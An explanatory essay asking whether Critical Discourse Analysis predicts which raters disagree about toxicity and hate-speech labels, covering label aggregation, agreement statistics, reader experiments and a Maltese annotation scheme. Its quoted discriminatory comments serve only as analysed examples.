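# Does Critical Discourse Analysis predict who will disagree about harm labels?

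## How harm labels are made and how Critical Discourse Analysis explains reading

Critical Discourse Analysis (CDA) is a family of approaches in linguistics for studying how language use expresses and maintains social power and ideology. It took shape around 1990 in the work of Norman Fairclough in Britain, Teun van Dijk in the Netherlands and Ruth Wodak in Austria, who analysed newspapers, interviews, political speeches and everyday talk. One of its claims is that people interpret a text using beliefs they share with the groups they belong to, so a sentence that strikes one reader as discriminatory can seem ordinary to another.

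Companies and researchers who build software to detect harmful text ask readers, called raters (or annotators, labellers or crowd workers), whether a text is toxic, hateful, offensive or unsafe. They then train models on these judgements, which are called harm labels. When raters disagree about a text, the dataset usually keeps only one label. If CDA is right about reading, some of the lost disagreement should result from what CDA would call the raters' position, meaning their place in society and the beliefs they hold because of it. However, Fairclough, van Dijk and Wodak were describing readers in general, so applying their account to paid raters is an inference.

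### From a comment to a classifier

A comment under a news story about housing might read, "We wait years for a flat. They get one the week they arrive." This comment is invented, but it closely resembles a complaint that van Dijk (1998), in *Opinions and ideologies in the press*, gives as an example of how people tell stories about minorities.

A team building a toxicity classifier collects many thousands of such comments, writes instructions for the raters and chooses a question, such as "Is this comment toxic?" Suppose five raters see the housing comment, and two tick "toxic" while three tick "not toxic". The team then has to combine the five answers into a form a model can learn from. This step is called aggregation, and the most common method is a majority vote, which would enter the housing comment in the dataset as "not toxic", coded as 0.

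During training, the classifier gives each comment a score p between 0 and 1, and the training procedure adjusts the classifier to minimize a penalty. For a comment labeled 0, the usual penalty is −log(1 − p), which is smallest when p is 0. The housing comment therefore trains the classifier toward a score of 0, just as a remark about the weather that none of the five raters called toxic would. If the team had stored the share of "toxic" votes, 0.4, as the label, the penalty would be −0.4 log p − 0.6 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.4, and the classifier could have learned that people disagree about comments like this one.

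The trained classifier then scores comments that no rater has seen. Its operator picks a cut-off, say 0.8, and hides comments that score higher or sends them to a moderator. New complaints about migrants and housing will tend to score low, since the classifier learned from an example labelled 0. Safety classifiers for chatbots work in much the same way, but they score users' prompts and the chatbot's replies.

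Chatbots also learn from human judgements more directly, through preference data. A rater reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, or scores each reply. Developers use many such judgements to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Here too, disagreement between raters tends to be lost early. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) report in *Position* that the major public preference datasets either had one annotator per example or merged several annotators' answers into a consensus, and they point to OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2022 work. They also cite an analysis of two newer datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which found disagreement in more than 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to plain annotation error. When developers train on merged labels, a model is rewarded as much for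 a decisive choice on examples where raters split as on examples where they agreed.

Labels today come from crowd workers on online platforms, from staff trained by a company, and from language models that judge text in place of people, often against a written policy. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each contributes to a given commercial model. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Chalkidis, who found that after 2022 the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training. Without knowing who the raters were, outsiders lack the most basic fact they need to judge whether the raters' position influenced such a model.

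### Raters as interchangeable parts

Publishing one label per text treats raters as neutral, even if nobody believes they are, because the dataset takes the same form whichever five people saw the comment. Suppose that 70% of possible raters in group A would flag the housing comment as toxic, but only 20% in group B. If all five raters come from group A, the probability that the majority will label it "toxic" is about 84%. If all five come from group B, it is about 6%. The published dataset would not normally show which group the raters came from.

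*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, traces the practice to the assumption of a "single ground truth", one correct answer that raters approach with more or less skill. Even some of the more refined methods keep this assumption. Dawid and Skene's 1979 statistical technique estimates each rater's typical errors and a hidden true label at the same time. It allows raters to differ only in how often and in what way they miss the true label. If one rater consistently sees contempt where the others see a complaint about housing, the technique will classify that rater as unreliable.

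Not every developer makes this assumption. HelpSteer2 first included only the average of several annotators' scores and later added the individual scores. Researchers who take an approach called perspectivism go further and argue for models that learn directly from diverse viewpoints. Xu and Jurgens sort the causes of disagreement into properties of the text (ambiguity, missing context), the task (unclear instructions, the choice of scale, fatigue) and the annotators. They also separate patterned variation from random variation. Position could explain only some of the patterned variation. The random variation is large. In one study they cite, which covered four language tasks, annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time, so some disagreement would remain even if all annotators believed the same things.

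Researchers usually summarise the amount of disagreement with an agreement coefficient. Raw percentages mislead, because two people who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by accident. Let two raters each flag 10 of 100 comments. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 82, nearly all of them comments that neither flagged. If they in fact agree on 88, Cohen's kappa, a common coefficient for two raters, compares the observed agreement with the accidental one:

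kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, so the 88% agreement is rather weak. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters, to scales with more than two steps and to datasets with gaps. We can't tell from either coefficient why people disagreed. Ten careless raters can produce a low value, and so can two camps of five whose members agree with each other but not with the other camp. Distinguishing these cases requires a theory of how readers interpret a text.

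### What the reader brings

CDA offers several such theories. In the interview *What Is Critical Discourse Analysis?* (Wodak and Kendall, 2007), Wodak insists that there is no single CDA approach and lists schools with different theoretical roots and methods. The schools share a political purpose. In *Critical Discourse Analysis* (2015), van Dijk defines the field as research on how text and talk enact, reproduce, legitimate and resist the abuse of social power, and adds that its practitioners take an explicit position against inequality. This matters when borrowing from CDA, because an analyst's judgment that a text is discriminatory is itself a reading made from a particular position.

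In *Language and Power*, Fairclough bases his account of reading on the psychology of comprehension. Readers match the features of a sentence against representations in long-term memory, which range from the shapes of words and the forms of grammar to the usual course of a story, the typical properties of kinds of people and the expected order of events in a familiar situation. Fairclough calls these representations "members' resources". Features of the text activate some of them, and the interpretation comes from both the text and the resources it activates. This matters for raters because the resources include ideological assumptions. *Critical discourse analysis in practice*, a set of lecture notes on the book, concludes from this that people within a single culture may interpret the same situation differently.

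Readers make sense of a text partly by supplying assumptions it leaves unstated. Fairclough (1995), in *Critical discourse analysis*, cites a police interview with a woman reporting a rape. One of the officers says that she frightens him. She asks why, and he replies that she is female and has "probably got a hell of a temper". His answer makes sense only if the listener assumes that women tend to have bad tempers and that people in a temper are frightening. Fairclough calls such assumptions ideological when they represent the world in one of several possible ways and that way belongs to a particular social group.

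He calls the process by which assumptions come to pass for common sense naturalisation, and treats it as a matter of degree. The most naturalised propositions are those that every member of a community takes as given and would defend, if challenged, by appealing to human nature. The belief about women's tempers had already lost much of its standing when he wrote, which he credits to the women's movement. The officers in the same interview also assumed that a frightened person must show visible signs of fear, and therefore that a woman who showed none had not been afraid. That assumption was far harder to notice. The degree of naturalisation ought to matter a good deal for harm labels, because a rater who holds an assumption as common sense does not notice it and so never considers whether it is harmful.

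Fairclough argues that interpretation depends on both the properties of the text and the varying resources of its readers. He defends close textual analysis against colleagues in media studies who wanted to study audiences instead, but concedes that his own papers refer to text production and rarely to text consumption. His theory of reading was therefore introduced with little evidence from actual readers. He also dropped an early concept that divided institutions into well-defined ideological blocs, because it gave too monolithic a picture. Expecting raters to fall into two distinct camps is closer to that early concept than to his later view.

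### Shared beliefs and personal models

Van Dijk explains in more detail how a person's place in society shapes their judgement of a text. His scheme starts with ideologies, the basic beliefs by which a group defines who belongs to it, what it values and how it relates to other groups. Ideologies organise the group's attitudes to particular issues, such as immigration. When someone reads about an event, they combine these shared attitudes with general knowledge and memories of earlier experiences and texts to form a mental model, which is their own picture of what happened, including their opinion of it. Van Dijk (2014), in *Discourse-Cognition-Society*, concludes that a recipient's model may differ from the one the speaker intended.

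He also insists that social structure has no direct effect on discourse. Class, gender or ethnicity can shape how someone writes or reads only through that person's beliefs. People also belong to several groups at once, and they hold their groups' ideologies in personal versions, some more complete than others. A rater's age and gender are therefore two steps away from the beliefs the theory is about, because they don't show which ideologies the rater's groups hold or the rater's own version of them.

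Readers form a model of the situation they are in as well as of the events they read about. In *Discourse, context and cognition*, van Dijk (2006) defines context as the participants' subjective construct of the communicative situation, including who is speaking to whom, in what role and for what purpose. He notes elsewhere that people often don't express an ideological opinion when their model of the situation makes it seem inappropriate. This also applies to labelling, because a rater has an employer, an instruction sheet and a rate of pay, and may choose the label the instructions seem to call for, regardless of what the comment meant to them.

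Van Dijk's best-known tool is the ideological square, a summary of how speakers present their own group and its opponents:

- emphasise our good properties and actions
- emphasise their bad properties and actions
- play down our bad properties and actions
- play down their good properties and actions

Van Dijk illustrates the square with *New York Times* editorials from 1993 on Israel's expulsion of some 400 Palestinians. The editorials called the expulsion a "blunder" and an "infraction", but wrote of the "terrorist crimes" and "fanatic determination" of Islamic extremists. Van Dijk grants that single examples prove little and that someone would have to count how often the pattern occurs. The square also describes writers, so applying it to raters requires another assumption, which is plausible but not part of the square. We have to assume that readers notice the pattern more readily when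 they belong to "them" or side with them, and accept it more readily when the "we" includes them.

Wodak adds historical context to Critical Discourse Analysis. Her discourse-historical approach grew out of research on antisemitism in post-war Austria, which she began after the Waldheim affair of 1986, when a presidential candidate's wartime role in the German army came under dispute. She moves back and forth between a text and its context, looking for alternative readings that cues in the text can justify. In the interview with Wodak and Kendall, she argues that evaluations "require much context knowledge" and that general norms may not suit a specific cultural setting. Raters typically see a comment without its thread, author or date, so only those who already recognise an old phrase can use its history to interpret it. An overview that shares the interview's title, *What is Critical Discourse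 Analysis?*, attributes to Fairclough and Wodak the view that "the right interpretation does not exist". Taken literally, this means there is no single correct reading for a ground-truth label to record.

### One comment, two readers

The housing comment contains no slur, insult or threat. If it demeans anyone, it is implicit discrimination, which means language that demeans or excludes a group without using any of these.

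One rater has spent six years on a waiting list and shares her neighbours' belief that newcomers get unfair priority. She readily assumes that "they" are migrants, that the flat is public housing, and that people who have lived in a place longer should be served first. The last assumption is so familiar to her that she does not notice making it. Her mental model is of a person with a justified complaint against the housing office, so she ticks "not toxic".

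Another rater grew up in a refugee family and has heard many versions of the sentence from classmates and politicians. He fills in the same referents but reads the comment differently. It presents "us" as patient and "them" as favoured, and it leaves out the hostel his parents lived in and any advantage "we" might have, so its two short sentences make three of the four moves in the square. It also gives no source for its claim. In his model, the writer is inviting others to resent people like him, and he ticks "toxic". The phrase "with every new wave" would have given him one more cue. Van Dijk analyses the metaphor of waves of immigrants as a picture of water in which "we" may drown, but to many readers it is simply how newspapers write about migration.

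Both raters can point to words in the comment, and neither has been careless. The theory does not imply that every tenant and every refugee's child will answer this way. A migrant who waited years for a flat may share the complaint, and a tenant active in a refugee charity may notice the contempt. Answers also depend on the wording of the question. The second rater might call the comment discriminatory and still say no if the instructions define toxicity as insults and threats. A CDA analyst would probably agree with the second rater's reading, but predicting labels requires only the claim that the two readings differ because of the readers' beliefs.

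There is a duller explanation for the same pair of ticks. He may simply be a stricter person who flags a great deal, whatever it is about. Separating the two explanations takes many texts and many raters, and the usual tool is a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for some raters being stricter and some texts being worse before it estimates the effect of a group or a belief. In its simplest form:

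log-odds that rater j flags text i = a + b·Gⱼ + uⱼ + vᵢ

The log-odds are a rescaled probability. Gⱼ is 1 if the rater belongs to the group of interest and 0 otherwise, uⱼ is the rater's personal strictness, and vᵢ is how bad the text looks to raters in general. The model treats the strictness values as draws from one common distribution, which makes the estimates less extreme for raters who labelled only a few texts. The number b is the threshold difference, meaning the group's overall tendency to flag more or less than other raters.

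Researchers test whether the gap between groups depends on the text by adding an interaction, c·Gⱼ·Mᵢ, where Mᵢ is 1 if the text concerns migrants. If c is clearly different from zero, there is a reading difference, meaning that the groups diverge more over some texts than others, and which group flags more may even depend on the text. Suppose one group flags 50% of the comments about migrants and 20% of those about landlords, while another flags 30% and 40%. If there are equally many comments of each kind, both groups flag 35% overall, and a researcher who compared only those totals would conclude that the groups agree.

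## What the theory predicts about labels and what would count against it

An interaction term can show that two groups of raters diverge more over some texts than others, but CDA doesn't predict how large the term should be or how many members of a group should share the group's typical reading. Without such predictions, an analyst can call almost any result ideological after seeing it. The analyst can attribute a split between tenants and refugees' children over the housing comment to their beliefs, and can explain agreement by saying that the assumption about who deserves a flat has become common sense to both groups. In *Whorf's Children*, the linguist Michael Stubbs (1997) accepted many of CDA's observations but doubted that it made testable claims about how language affects thought. Anyone applying CDA to labels therefore has to specify, before looking at the data, which pattern they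 expect and which would count against the theory.

### Five predictions

The five predictions below are inferences from CDA's account of reading.

| | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raters' measured beliefs predict their labels better than demographic categories do. | Age, gender or ethnicity predicts labels as well as beliefs do, or predicts them just as strongly among raters who hold the same beliefs. |
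| 2 | The gap between positions depends on whom the text attacks. | The gap keeps its size and direction whoever the target is. |
| 3 | The gap is wider for implicit discrimination than for slurs, insults and threats. | The gap is as wide or wider for explicit language. |
| 4 | The majority label follows the position most common among the raters. | A different mix of raters produces the same majority labels. |
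| 5 | Written rules do not make labels neutral. | Raters from different positions label alike once they apply the same rules. |

Van Dijk claims that social structure affects reading only through what people believe. The theory therefore predicts that adding a good measure of belief to the regression should shrink b, the effect of the group, towards zero. The measure has to be independent of the labels. Stubbs demands this of all research on language and thought, because it is circular to infer people's beliefs from their language and then explain the language by those beliefs. A questionnaire avoids this as long as its questions do not repeat the labelling task in other words. Raters' answers when asked whether complaints about migrants are racist, for example, would predict their labels very well but explain little. The questions also need to fit the topic, as in a study of anti-Black posts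 that measured raters' beliefs directly. A single left-right scale reveals little about someone's views on housing, so if it predicts labels badly, that may be because it measures the relevant beliefs poorly.

The prediction about targets rests on the ideological square and the assumption that readers notice hostility more readily when they side with its target. A rater who sides with migrants should flag the housing comment more often than one who sides with the tenants on the waiting list. For a comment that expresses contempt for council tenants, the gap should narrow or reverse. A reversal is the most informative result, because a general difference in strictness between raters cannot produce one.

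A change in the size of the gap is weaker evidence, because the gap in percentage points can vary between texts even when the groups differ only in strictness. Suppose the log-odds of flagging are 1.25 higher in a strict group than in a lenient one for every text. If the lenient group flags one text at 40% and another at 90%, the strict group flags the first at 70% and the second at 97%. The gap is 30 points for the first text and 7 for the second.

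This arithmetic matters even more for implicit discrimination. Most readers will recognise a slur as an insult even if they disagree about immigration, because they have little to infer. They must infer nearly everything that would make the housing comment hostile, and those who take the missing assumption for granted will not notice it. So CDA leads us to expect wider gaps for implicit language. But most raters also flag slurs, and when percentages are close to 100%, a constant difference in strictness produces only a small gap between them. A pure threshold difference could therefore look like support for CDA in a table of percentages. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing log-odds, or by comparing implicit and explicit texts that raters overall flag about equally often.

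The prediction that the mix of raters affects majority labels hardly needs CDA, because it follows whenever two groups flag a text at different rates, for whatever reason. CDA adds that changing the mix should make some texts more likely to be labeled harmful and others less likely. In practice, majority labels might not change as predicted if the gaps between groups are too small or occur mainly on texts with a lopsided vote.

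Written rules are texts too, and raters have to interpret them. A rule against "demeaning" people for their origin leaves each rater to decide whether a complaint about flats demeans anyone. Rules should still remove some disagreement, so a rise in overall agreement does not count against CDA. The relevant test is whether a gap remains between raters with different positions. A defender of CDA could argue that even unanimous labels would be partisan, because whoever wrote the rules had a position. A defender who used this argument to explain away every case of agreement would no longer be predicting anything, but researchers could test part of it by asking people with opposed views to write separate rules and giving both sets to comparable raters.

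### Rival explanations

Raters also disagree for reasons unrelated to position, and carelessness is the simplest. Random clicking creates a gap between groups only if it is more common in one of them. Filtering out careless raters can also remove some of the people whose position is clearest. In *Animals vs. Armies* (2021), an experiment on metaphors for immigration, Christopher Hart excluded 10 of 180 participants because they gave the same rating to all eight statements about immigrants. But every statement was negative or called for restrictions, so a firm supporter of immigration could have sincerely chosen "strongly disagree" for all eight.

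Some texts are ambiguous to everyone. Stubbs discusses the passive without an agent, as in the invented example "Ten families were moved out of the hostel". The writer may have left out who moved them to hide it, because everybody knows it, because it doesn't matter or because the sentence is shorter that way. If raters pick a reading more or less by chance, they will disagree as much within groups as between them, and the same rater may answer differently a week later. Ambiguity competes with CDA as an explanation only if raters pick this way, because CDA also predicts that texts will be ambiguous and that beliefs influence which reading a person picks.

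An unclear task can make raters disagree even when they read a text the same way. One may take "toxic" to mean rude, while another takes it to mean prejudiced. If so, a clearer question should remove most of the disagreement. An unclear task is harder to rule out as the cause when groups use the word differently in everyday life, because the misunderstanding then varies by group.

A difference in thresholds is a more serious rival explanation, and a study that showed one hateful post to people in ten countries provides some evidence for it. Thresholds can also depend on beliefs, such as the belief that adults should put up with offensive speech, so measured beliefs could predict labels well even if everyone read each text the same way. The predictions about targets and implicit language separate the two explanations better, because a group that is merely stricter should be stricter about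 every target and about explicit as well as implicit language.

Finally, individuals differ in ways that group membership does not explain. Two people with the same background and politics may differ in temperament, or one may have spent years moderating a forum. The regression captures each rater's general strictness in uⱼ, but a rater may also be especially sensitive to one topic, which requires another term. If most of the patterned variation is of this kind, knowing a rater's position will barely improve a guess at their next label. Van Dijk allows people to hold personal versions of their group's ideology, so a defender of the theory could attribute any failed prediction to those versions. A dataset builder could not then use the theory to predict how raters will label until the builder had seen some of their labels.

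### How the pool of raters changes the label

Suppose post A demeans migrants and post B demeans council tenants. Group L flags post A at 70% and post B at 40%, and group R does the reverse. Each group flags 55% of the two posts taken together, so neither is stricter overall. A team draws three independent raters for each post from a pool that is 80% L and keeps the majority label. The probability that a randomly drawn rater flags post A is

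p = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64

The post gets the label "harmful" if at least two of the three raters flag it. Exactly two can do so in three ways, and all three in one way, so the probability of that label is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.44 + 0.26 = 0.70

If 80% of the pool is R, p falls to 0.46 and the probability of a harmful label falls to about 44%. The table compares this with a pure threshold difference, in which group L flags each post 70% of the time and group R flags each post 40% of the time.

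| Probability of the label "harmful" | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading difference, pool 80% L | 70% | 44% |
| Reading difference, pool 80% R | 44% | 70% |
| Threshold difference, pool 80% L | 70% | 70% |
| Threshold difference, pool 80% R | 44% | 44% |

With a threshold difference, changing the pool makes the whole dataset stricter or more lenient. A team would notice the change in the share of harmful labels, and the classifier's operator could partly compensate by changing the cut-off. With a reading difference, the share of harmful labels stays at about 57% in both pools, so a team monitoring only that share would see nothing unusual. But a classifier trained on labels from the L pool would tend to score posts like A above posts like B, while one trained on labels from the R pool would tend to do the reverse. Changing the cut-off can't correct this because it doesn't change the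 order of the posts.

Adding more raters from the same pool would not help either. With eleven raters per post, the probability that post A gets the harmful label rises to about 83% in the L pool and falls to about 39% in the R pool. The difference between the pools grows from 26 points to 44 because a larger panel more reliably matches its pool's majority opinion.

### The analyst's reading and the reader's

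The invented figures are based on the assumption that readers respond to wording as CDA describes. For a long time, most of the evidence for this came from analysts' own readings. The applied linguist Henry Widdowson objected in a 1995 review of Fairclough's work that "interpretation in support of belief takes precedence over analysis in support of theory". Stubbs, who quotes the review, explains how this can happen. Fairclough and Roger Fowler, who helped originate the critical linguistics that preceded CDA, both list grammatical forms that are likely to carry ideology, yet both deny that anyone can read ideology off a text mechanically. Stubbs concludes that the interpretation must come from knowledge the analysts have never spelled out. Fowler observed of much work in the field that "the reader simply is not theorized". *Critical Discourse Analysis and Its Critics* (Breeze, 2011), a review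 of some twenty years of criticism, still lists reader response among the disputed areas.

The objection only slightly weakens predictions about disagreement, because they do not require the analyst to be right about a comment. It does affect how researchers test them, since someone has to decide which posts contain implicit discrimination and whom each post attacks. If that person relies on their own reading alone, the test partly measures which raters resemble the analyst. Instead, several people with different views could sort the posts before anyone sees the labels.

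Even trained analysts notice different things. In *Event-frames affect blame assignment and perception of aggression* (2018), Hart describes an exercise in which the linguist Paul Baker compared five analysts who had worked independently on the same newspaper texts. At least three of the five made the same observation in only about a quarter of cases. This figure exaggerates how much they disagreed, because they chose their own methods and an analyst who left a feature out of a report may not have disputed it. Even so, the result gives little support for treating any one analyst as a typical reader.

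### Experiments with readers

One way to answer the objection is to show the texts to readers. In 2015 the linguist Nicholas Subtirelu published a study of RateMyProfessors, a website where students review their instructors. The public broadcaster KPBS (2015) reported that he searched the reviews for words such as "accent", "English" and "thick", and found that students almost always mentioned the language abilities of instructors with Asian names. Some comments defended the instructor, along the lines of "She has an accent, but it's not hard to understand". Subtirelu thought that even these did harm. The student newspaper Pepperdine Graphic quotes his argument that "but" presents the accent as an initial "problem" and contrasts the rest of the sentence with it.

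That was an analyst's interpretation. Subtirelu and Gopavaram (2016) tested it in *Crowdsourcing Critical Discourse Analysis* using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks where dataset builders also recruit raters. Readers were slightly less willing to take a course when comments mentioned the instructor's accent, without disparaging it, than when the comments left the accent out. Subtirelu and Gopavaram then examined whether other features of the comments might explain the differing reactions.

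On average, then, Subtirelu was right about how readers would respond. But the comparison changed two things at once, because readers learned that the instructor had an accent and also saw it presented as a drawback. Learning about the accent may have been enough to put some of them off. The slight average effect could also come from a small shift in every reader or a large shift in a few, and only the second would suggest that position matters. The comparison also measured willingness to take a course, not harm labels. Someone who absorbs the comment's assumption and avoids the course may be the least likely to flag the comment as discriminatory.

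Hart's 2018 experiment separated the wording from the topic more cleanly. He had noticed that British coverage of protests differed between newspapers. The *Guardian* tended to describe police and protesters as fighting each other, and the *Telegraph* tended to describe protesters as attacking police. He wrote four versions of a short report about a protest in an invented city and showed one to each of 152 unpaid volunteers recruited on Reddit. In two versions the protesters attacked the police, described in the active voice in one and the passive in the other. In the other two, the sides "clashed" and went on to "trade punches", with either the protesters or the police named first.

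Of those who read about an attack, 76% put the blame fully or mainly on the protesters. Of those who read about a clash, 31% did so and 45% blamed both sides equally. Perhaps the readers believed the report, since an attack has one aggressor and a clash has two. That less easily explains the effect of word order. Among readers of the "clashed" versions, 46% blamed the protesters when the protesters were mentioned first and only 15% when the police were, although the reported events were the same. Hart had also predicted that the passive voice would make the protesters seem more aggressive than the active voice would, but it made no difference. An analyst working alone could not have known which of these predictions would fail.

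The experiment also gives weak evidence that readers responded to the wording differently depending on their politics. Participants said whether they felt closer to Labour or the Conservatives, or to the equivalent American parties, which is a far cruder measure than ideology in CDA's sense. Party affiliation had no significant effect on whom they blamed. But Labour and Democrat supporters rated the protesters as more aggressive when they read about an attack than when they read about a clash, whereas the wording had no significant effect on Conservative and Republican supporters. Hart suggests that the Conservative and Republican group had a more entrenched view of protesters. However, that group had only 30 participants, compared with 122 in the other, and Hart tested the two groups separately. A test on 30 people can easily miss an effect that a test on 122 detects, so the result does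 not establish that the groups responded differently.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Lancaster University's *Articles & Chapters*, a list of Hart's publications, summarises two in which fire metaphors for unrest increased support for police use of water cannon when readers saw no competing images. In *Animals vs. Armies*, Hart gave 170 British readers a news report in which immigrants were "swarming" into the country, "marching" into it or "coming" into it. Average agreement with hostile statements about immigrants, on a nine-point scale, was lower with the animal and army metaphors (4.09) than with the literal wording (4.53). Hart had predicted that the metaphors would increase agreement.

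Hart concludes that extreme metaphors provoke resistance. His statistics support this only weakly, because he counted results as significant at p < 0.10, twice the usual limit, and an ordinary two-sided test of this difference gives a p of about 0.17. His results show more clearly that the original prediction failed. That failure conflicts with an American experiment by Utych, cited by Hart, in which describing immigration as a disease led to more negative attitudes.

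Hart also asked readers what had influenced their answers. About 22% of those who saw a metaphor mentioned the negative language, against 2% of those who saw the literal version. This fits the reasoning behind the prediction about implicit discrimination, since readers are more likely to notice hostility when the wording is blatant. The political results fit it less well. Readers who rated themselves conservative agreed with the hostile statements more than liberals did, by 5.45 to 3.51, and Hart found no sign that the wording changed the gap. That resembles a threshold difference, but the sample had only about 35 conservatives, roughly a dozen per version, which is too few to rule out a moderate interaction.

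## Maltese newspaper comments: a labelling scheme drawn from discourse analysis

Hart and Subtirelu studied how wording affects readers, but neither asked anyone to label a text as harmful. Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues at the University of Malta did so in *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), using CDA to write the questions that raters answered. Most hate speech datasets at the time recorded a single yes or no, and the researchers suspected that raters disagreed partly because the usual question was a bad one.

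### Reading the comments for strategies

The researchers started with comments collected for C.O.N.T.A.C.T., an EU-funded project in which teams in ten countries studied online hate speech. The Maltese team took 1,130 comments on migration and 1,109 on LGBTIQ+ matters, about 41,000 words of each, from local news portals in 2015 and early 2016. The analysts first sorted them by stance towards the minority. In her doctoral thesis, *Xenophobic Hate Speech in Malta*, Vella Muskat (2024) reports that 32.3% of the migration data was negative and 16.3% positive. The LGBTIQ+ data was 18.7% negative and 24.2% positive.

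The analysts then read each negative comment closely to identify its discursive strategies, the ways it conveys the attitude. Slurs, metaphors and sweeping generalisations are visible in the wording, while jokes, stereotypes and veiled threats depend more on what the reader infers.

One commenter thought the problem affected all of Europe but was worse in Malta because the country is small, and wrote, "Malta simply has not got the room to keep receiving these people." The sentence contains no insult, and the worry about space may be sincere. Assimakopoulos and colleagues argue that "these people" nevertheless separates an "us" who belong on the island and deserve its resources from a "them" who do not.

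Another commenter denied being racist and added, "Do not mix racism with illegals please!" The noun "illegals" reduces people to their legal status, even as the writer disclaims prejudice. A third accepted that people marry for love, but wrote that "swans mate for life, male and female, not male and male". This comment presents heterosexuality as natural and everything else as a departure from it, without insulting gay people.

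Assimakopoulos and Vella Muskat, who carried out the Maltese analysis, argued that this kind of reading can reveal the values behind a population's negative stance towards minorities. But they relied on their own readings. The analysis was too detailed for several people to repeat, so nobody measured whether other analysts would have found the same strategies. This matters because the findings of Baker's five analysts overlapped so little.

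### Replacing the question

The comments ranged from remarks about space to calls for execution, and the team wanted labels that captured this range. They borrowed a four-step scale from the sociologist Anthony Cortese. They then devised a labelling scheme, and the last column of the table shows which answers in that scheme place a comment at each step of the scale.

| Cortese's step | Example | Answers under the Maltese scheme |
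|---|---|---|
| Unintentional discrimination | Calling Black people "coloured" without meaning to offend | Negative about a minority, with no suggestion or threat |
| Conscious discrimination | Calling migrants "invaders" | The same |
| Inciting discriminatory hatred | Claiming that migrants bring contagious diseases | Negative about a minority, with a non-violent suggestion |
| Inciting discriminatory violence | Proposing that members of a minority be executed | Negative about a minority, with a threat or a call for violence |

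Hate speech laws mostly cover the last two steps, but in everyday use "hate speech" can mean almost any abusive remark. Raters could therefore disagree simply because some had the legal meaning in mind and others the everyday one. The team dropped the term from the question mainly for this reason.

They also hoped to reduce the influence of raters' "own views and attitudes towards the minority groups". They relied on CDA for this, and quoted Fowler's remark that the beliefs encoded in language lie "below the threshold of notice for anyone who accepts the discourse as 'natural'". But a better-worded question can't easily make raters notice an assumption they share with the commenter.

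In place of "Is this hate speech?", raters answered a series of questions:

1. Is the attitude in the comment positive, negative or neutral?
2. If it is negative, does it target an individual or a group? If an individual, is that because of the person's membership of a group? Which group?
3. How does the comment express the attitude? Raters tick all that apply from derogatory term, generalisation, insult, sarcasm, stereotyping, suggestion and threat.
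4. If it makes a suggestion, does the suggestion call for violence?

The researchers then derived the label themselves. They counted a negative comment about a protected minority as hate speech if it contained a suggestion or a threat, and as discrimination otherwise. Anyone who prefers a wider or narrower definition can apply it later without hiring new raters.

The scheme fits Cortese's scale only loosely. Its first question excludes a friendly comment that uses an outdated word, although such a comment is a textbook case of unintentional discrimination. The claim about contagious diseases belongs at the third step, but a rater who reads "suggestion" as a proposal would tick "stereotyping" and so place it lower.

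The answers also don't separate unintentional from conscious discrimination, since raters cannot see what a writer intended. Assimakopoulos and colleagues suggest, as an admittedly crude rule of thumb, that the more raters notice the discrimination, the more likely it was conscious, because unintentional discrimination tends to escape notice. If CDA is right, though, how many raters notice depends on who they are, so conscious discrimination could look unintentional if the raters share the writer's assumptions.

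Under this scheme, raters could still disagree about the target of the invented housing comment. The rater who sees a complaint about the housing office would mark the attitude as negative and name the office as its target. The refugees' son would name migrants and tick "generalisation". Their readings differ as much as before, but neither rater has found a suggestion or a threat, so both sets of answers produce the label "not hate speech".

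### The pilot test

The team tested the scheme on 24 people, mostly academics and students aged 21 to 60, in two groups of 12 balanced by age and gender. All 24 independently labelled the same 15 comments. One group read the definition in the Maltese Criminal Code and decided whether each comment was hate speech. The other answered the layered questions, and the researchers converted the answers into a yes or no.

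Three of the comments incited violence against migrants, and three were discriminatory without inciting anything. Another three were negative about someone other than migrants, three were positive about migrants, and three were ambiguous.

Pairs of raters agreed 76.8% of the time on average with the yes-or-no question and 84.6% with the layered questions. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, rose from 0.54 to 0.69. Randolph's kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.58, but with two categories it should equal twice the raw agreement minus one, which gives 0.54 and 0.69.

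Fifteen comments is a very small sample. When 12 raters split six to six on a comment, 30 of the 66 possible pairs agree, or about 45%. If two of the 15 comments had gone from an even split to unanimity, average agreement would have risen by about 7 points, nearly the whole difference between the schemes. The groups also consisted of different people, so one group may have held more uniform views by chance.

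Even if the improvement is real, part of it may come from converting the layered answers to a yes-or-no label. Raters using the layered questions agreed fairly well on a comment's attitude and target, but much less on how it expressed the attitude. A rater who ticked "sarcasm" and one who ticked "stereotyping" both ended up with a no. The higher kappa therefore measures agreement on the derived label, and is weak evidence that raters understood the comments in the same way.

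The researchers balanced the groups by age and gender but did not record the raters' politics or views on migration. The pilot is relevant to implicit language and the design of labelling tasks, but it cannot show that ideology drives the disagreement. Some raters told the researchers afterwards that they had trouble distancing themselves from the commenter's attitude, and were tempted to mark a comment as negative when it opposed their own views. If people on both sides did this, supporters of migration would mark more anti-migrant comments as negative and opponents would mark more pro-migrant ones, which is the reversal CDA predicts. But these were informal remarks from an unstated number of people. The researchers treated the temptation as a fault to correct in the next version of the instructions.

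The evidence on implicit language is also indirect. The team did not report agreement separately for each kind of comment, so we don't know whether raters disagreed more about implicitly discriminatory comments, as predicted. They cite a 2019 study by Salminen and colleagues in which raters scored comments from 1 (not hateful) to 4 (very hateful) and agreed more at the ends of the scale than in the middle. This fits the prediction, but we would also see this pattern if some raters were stricter than others.

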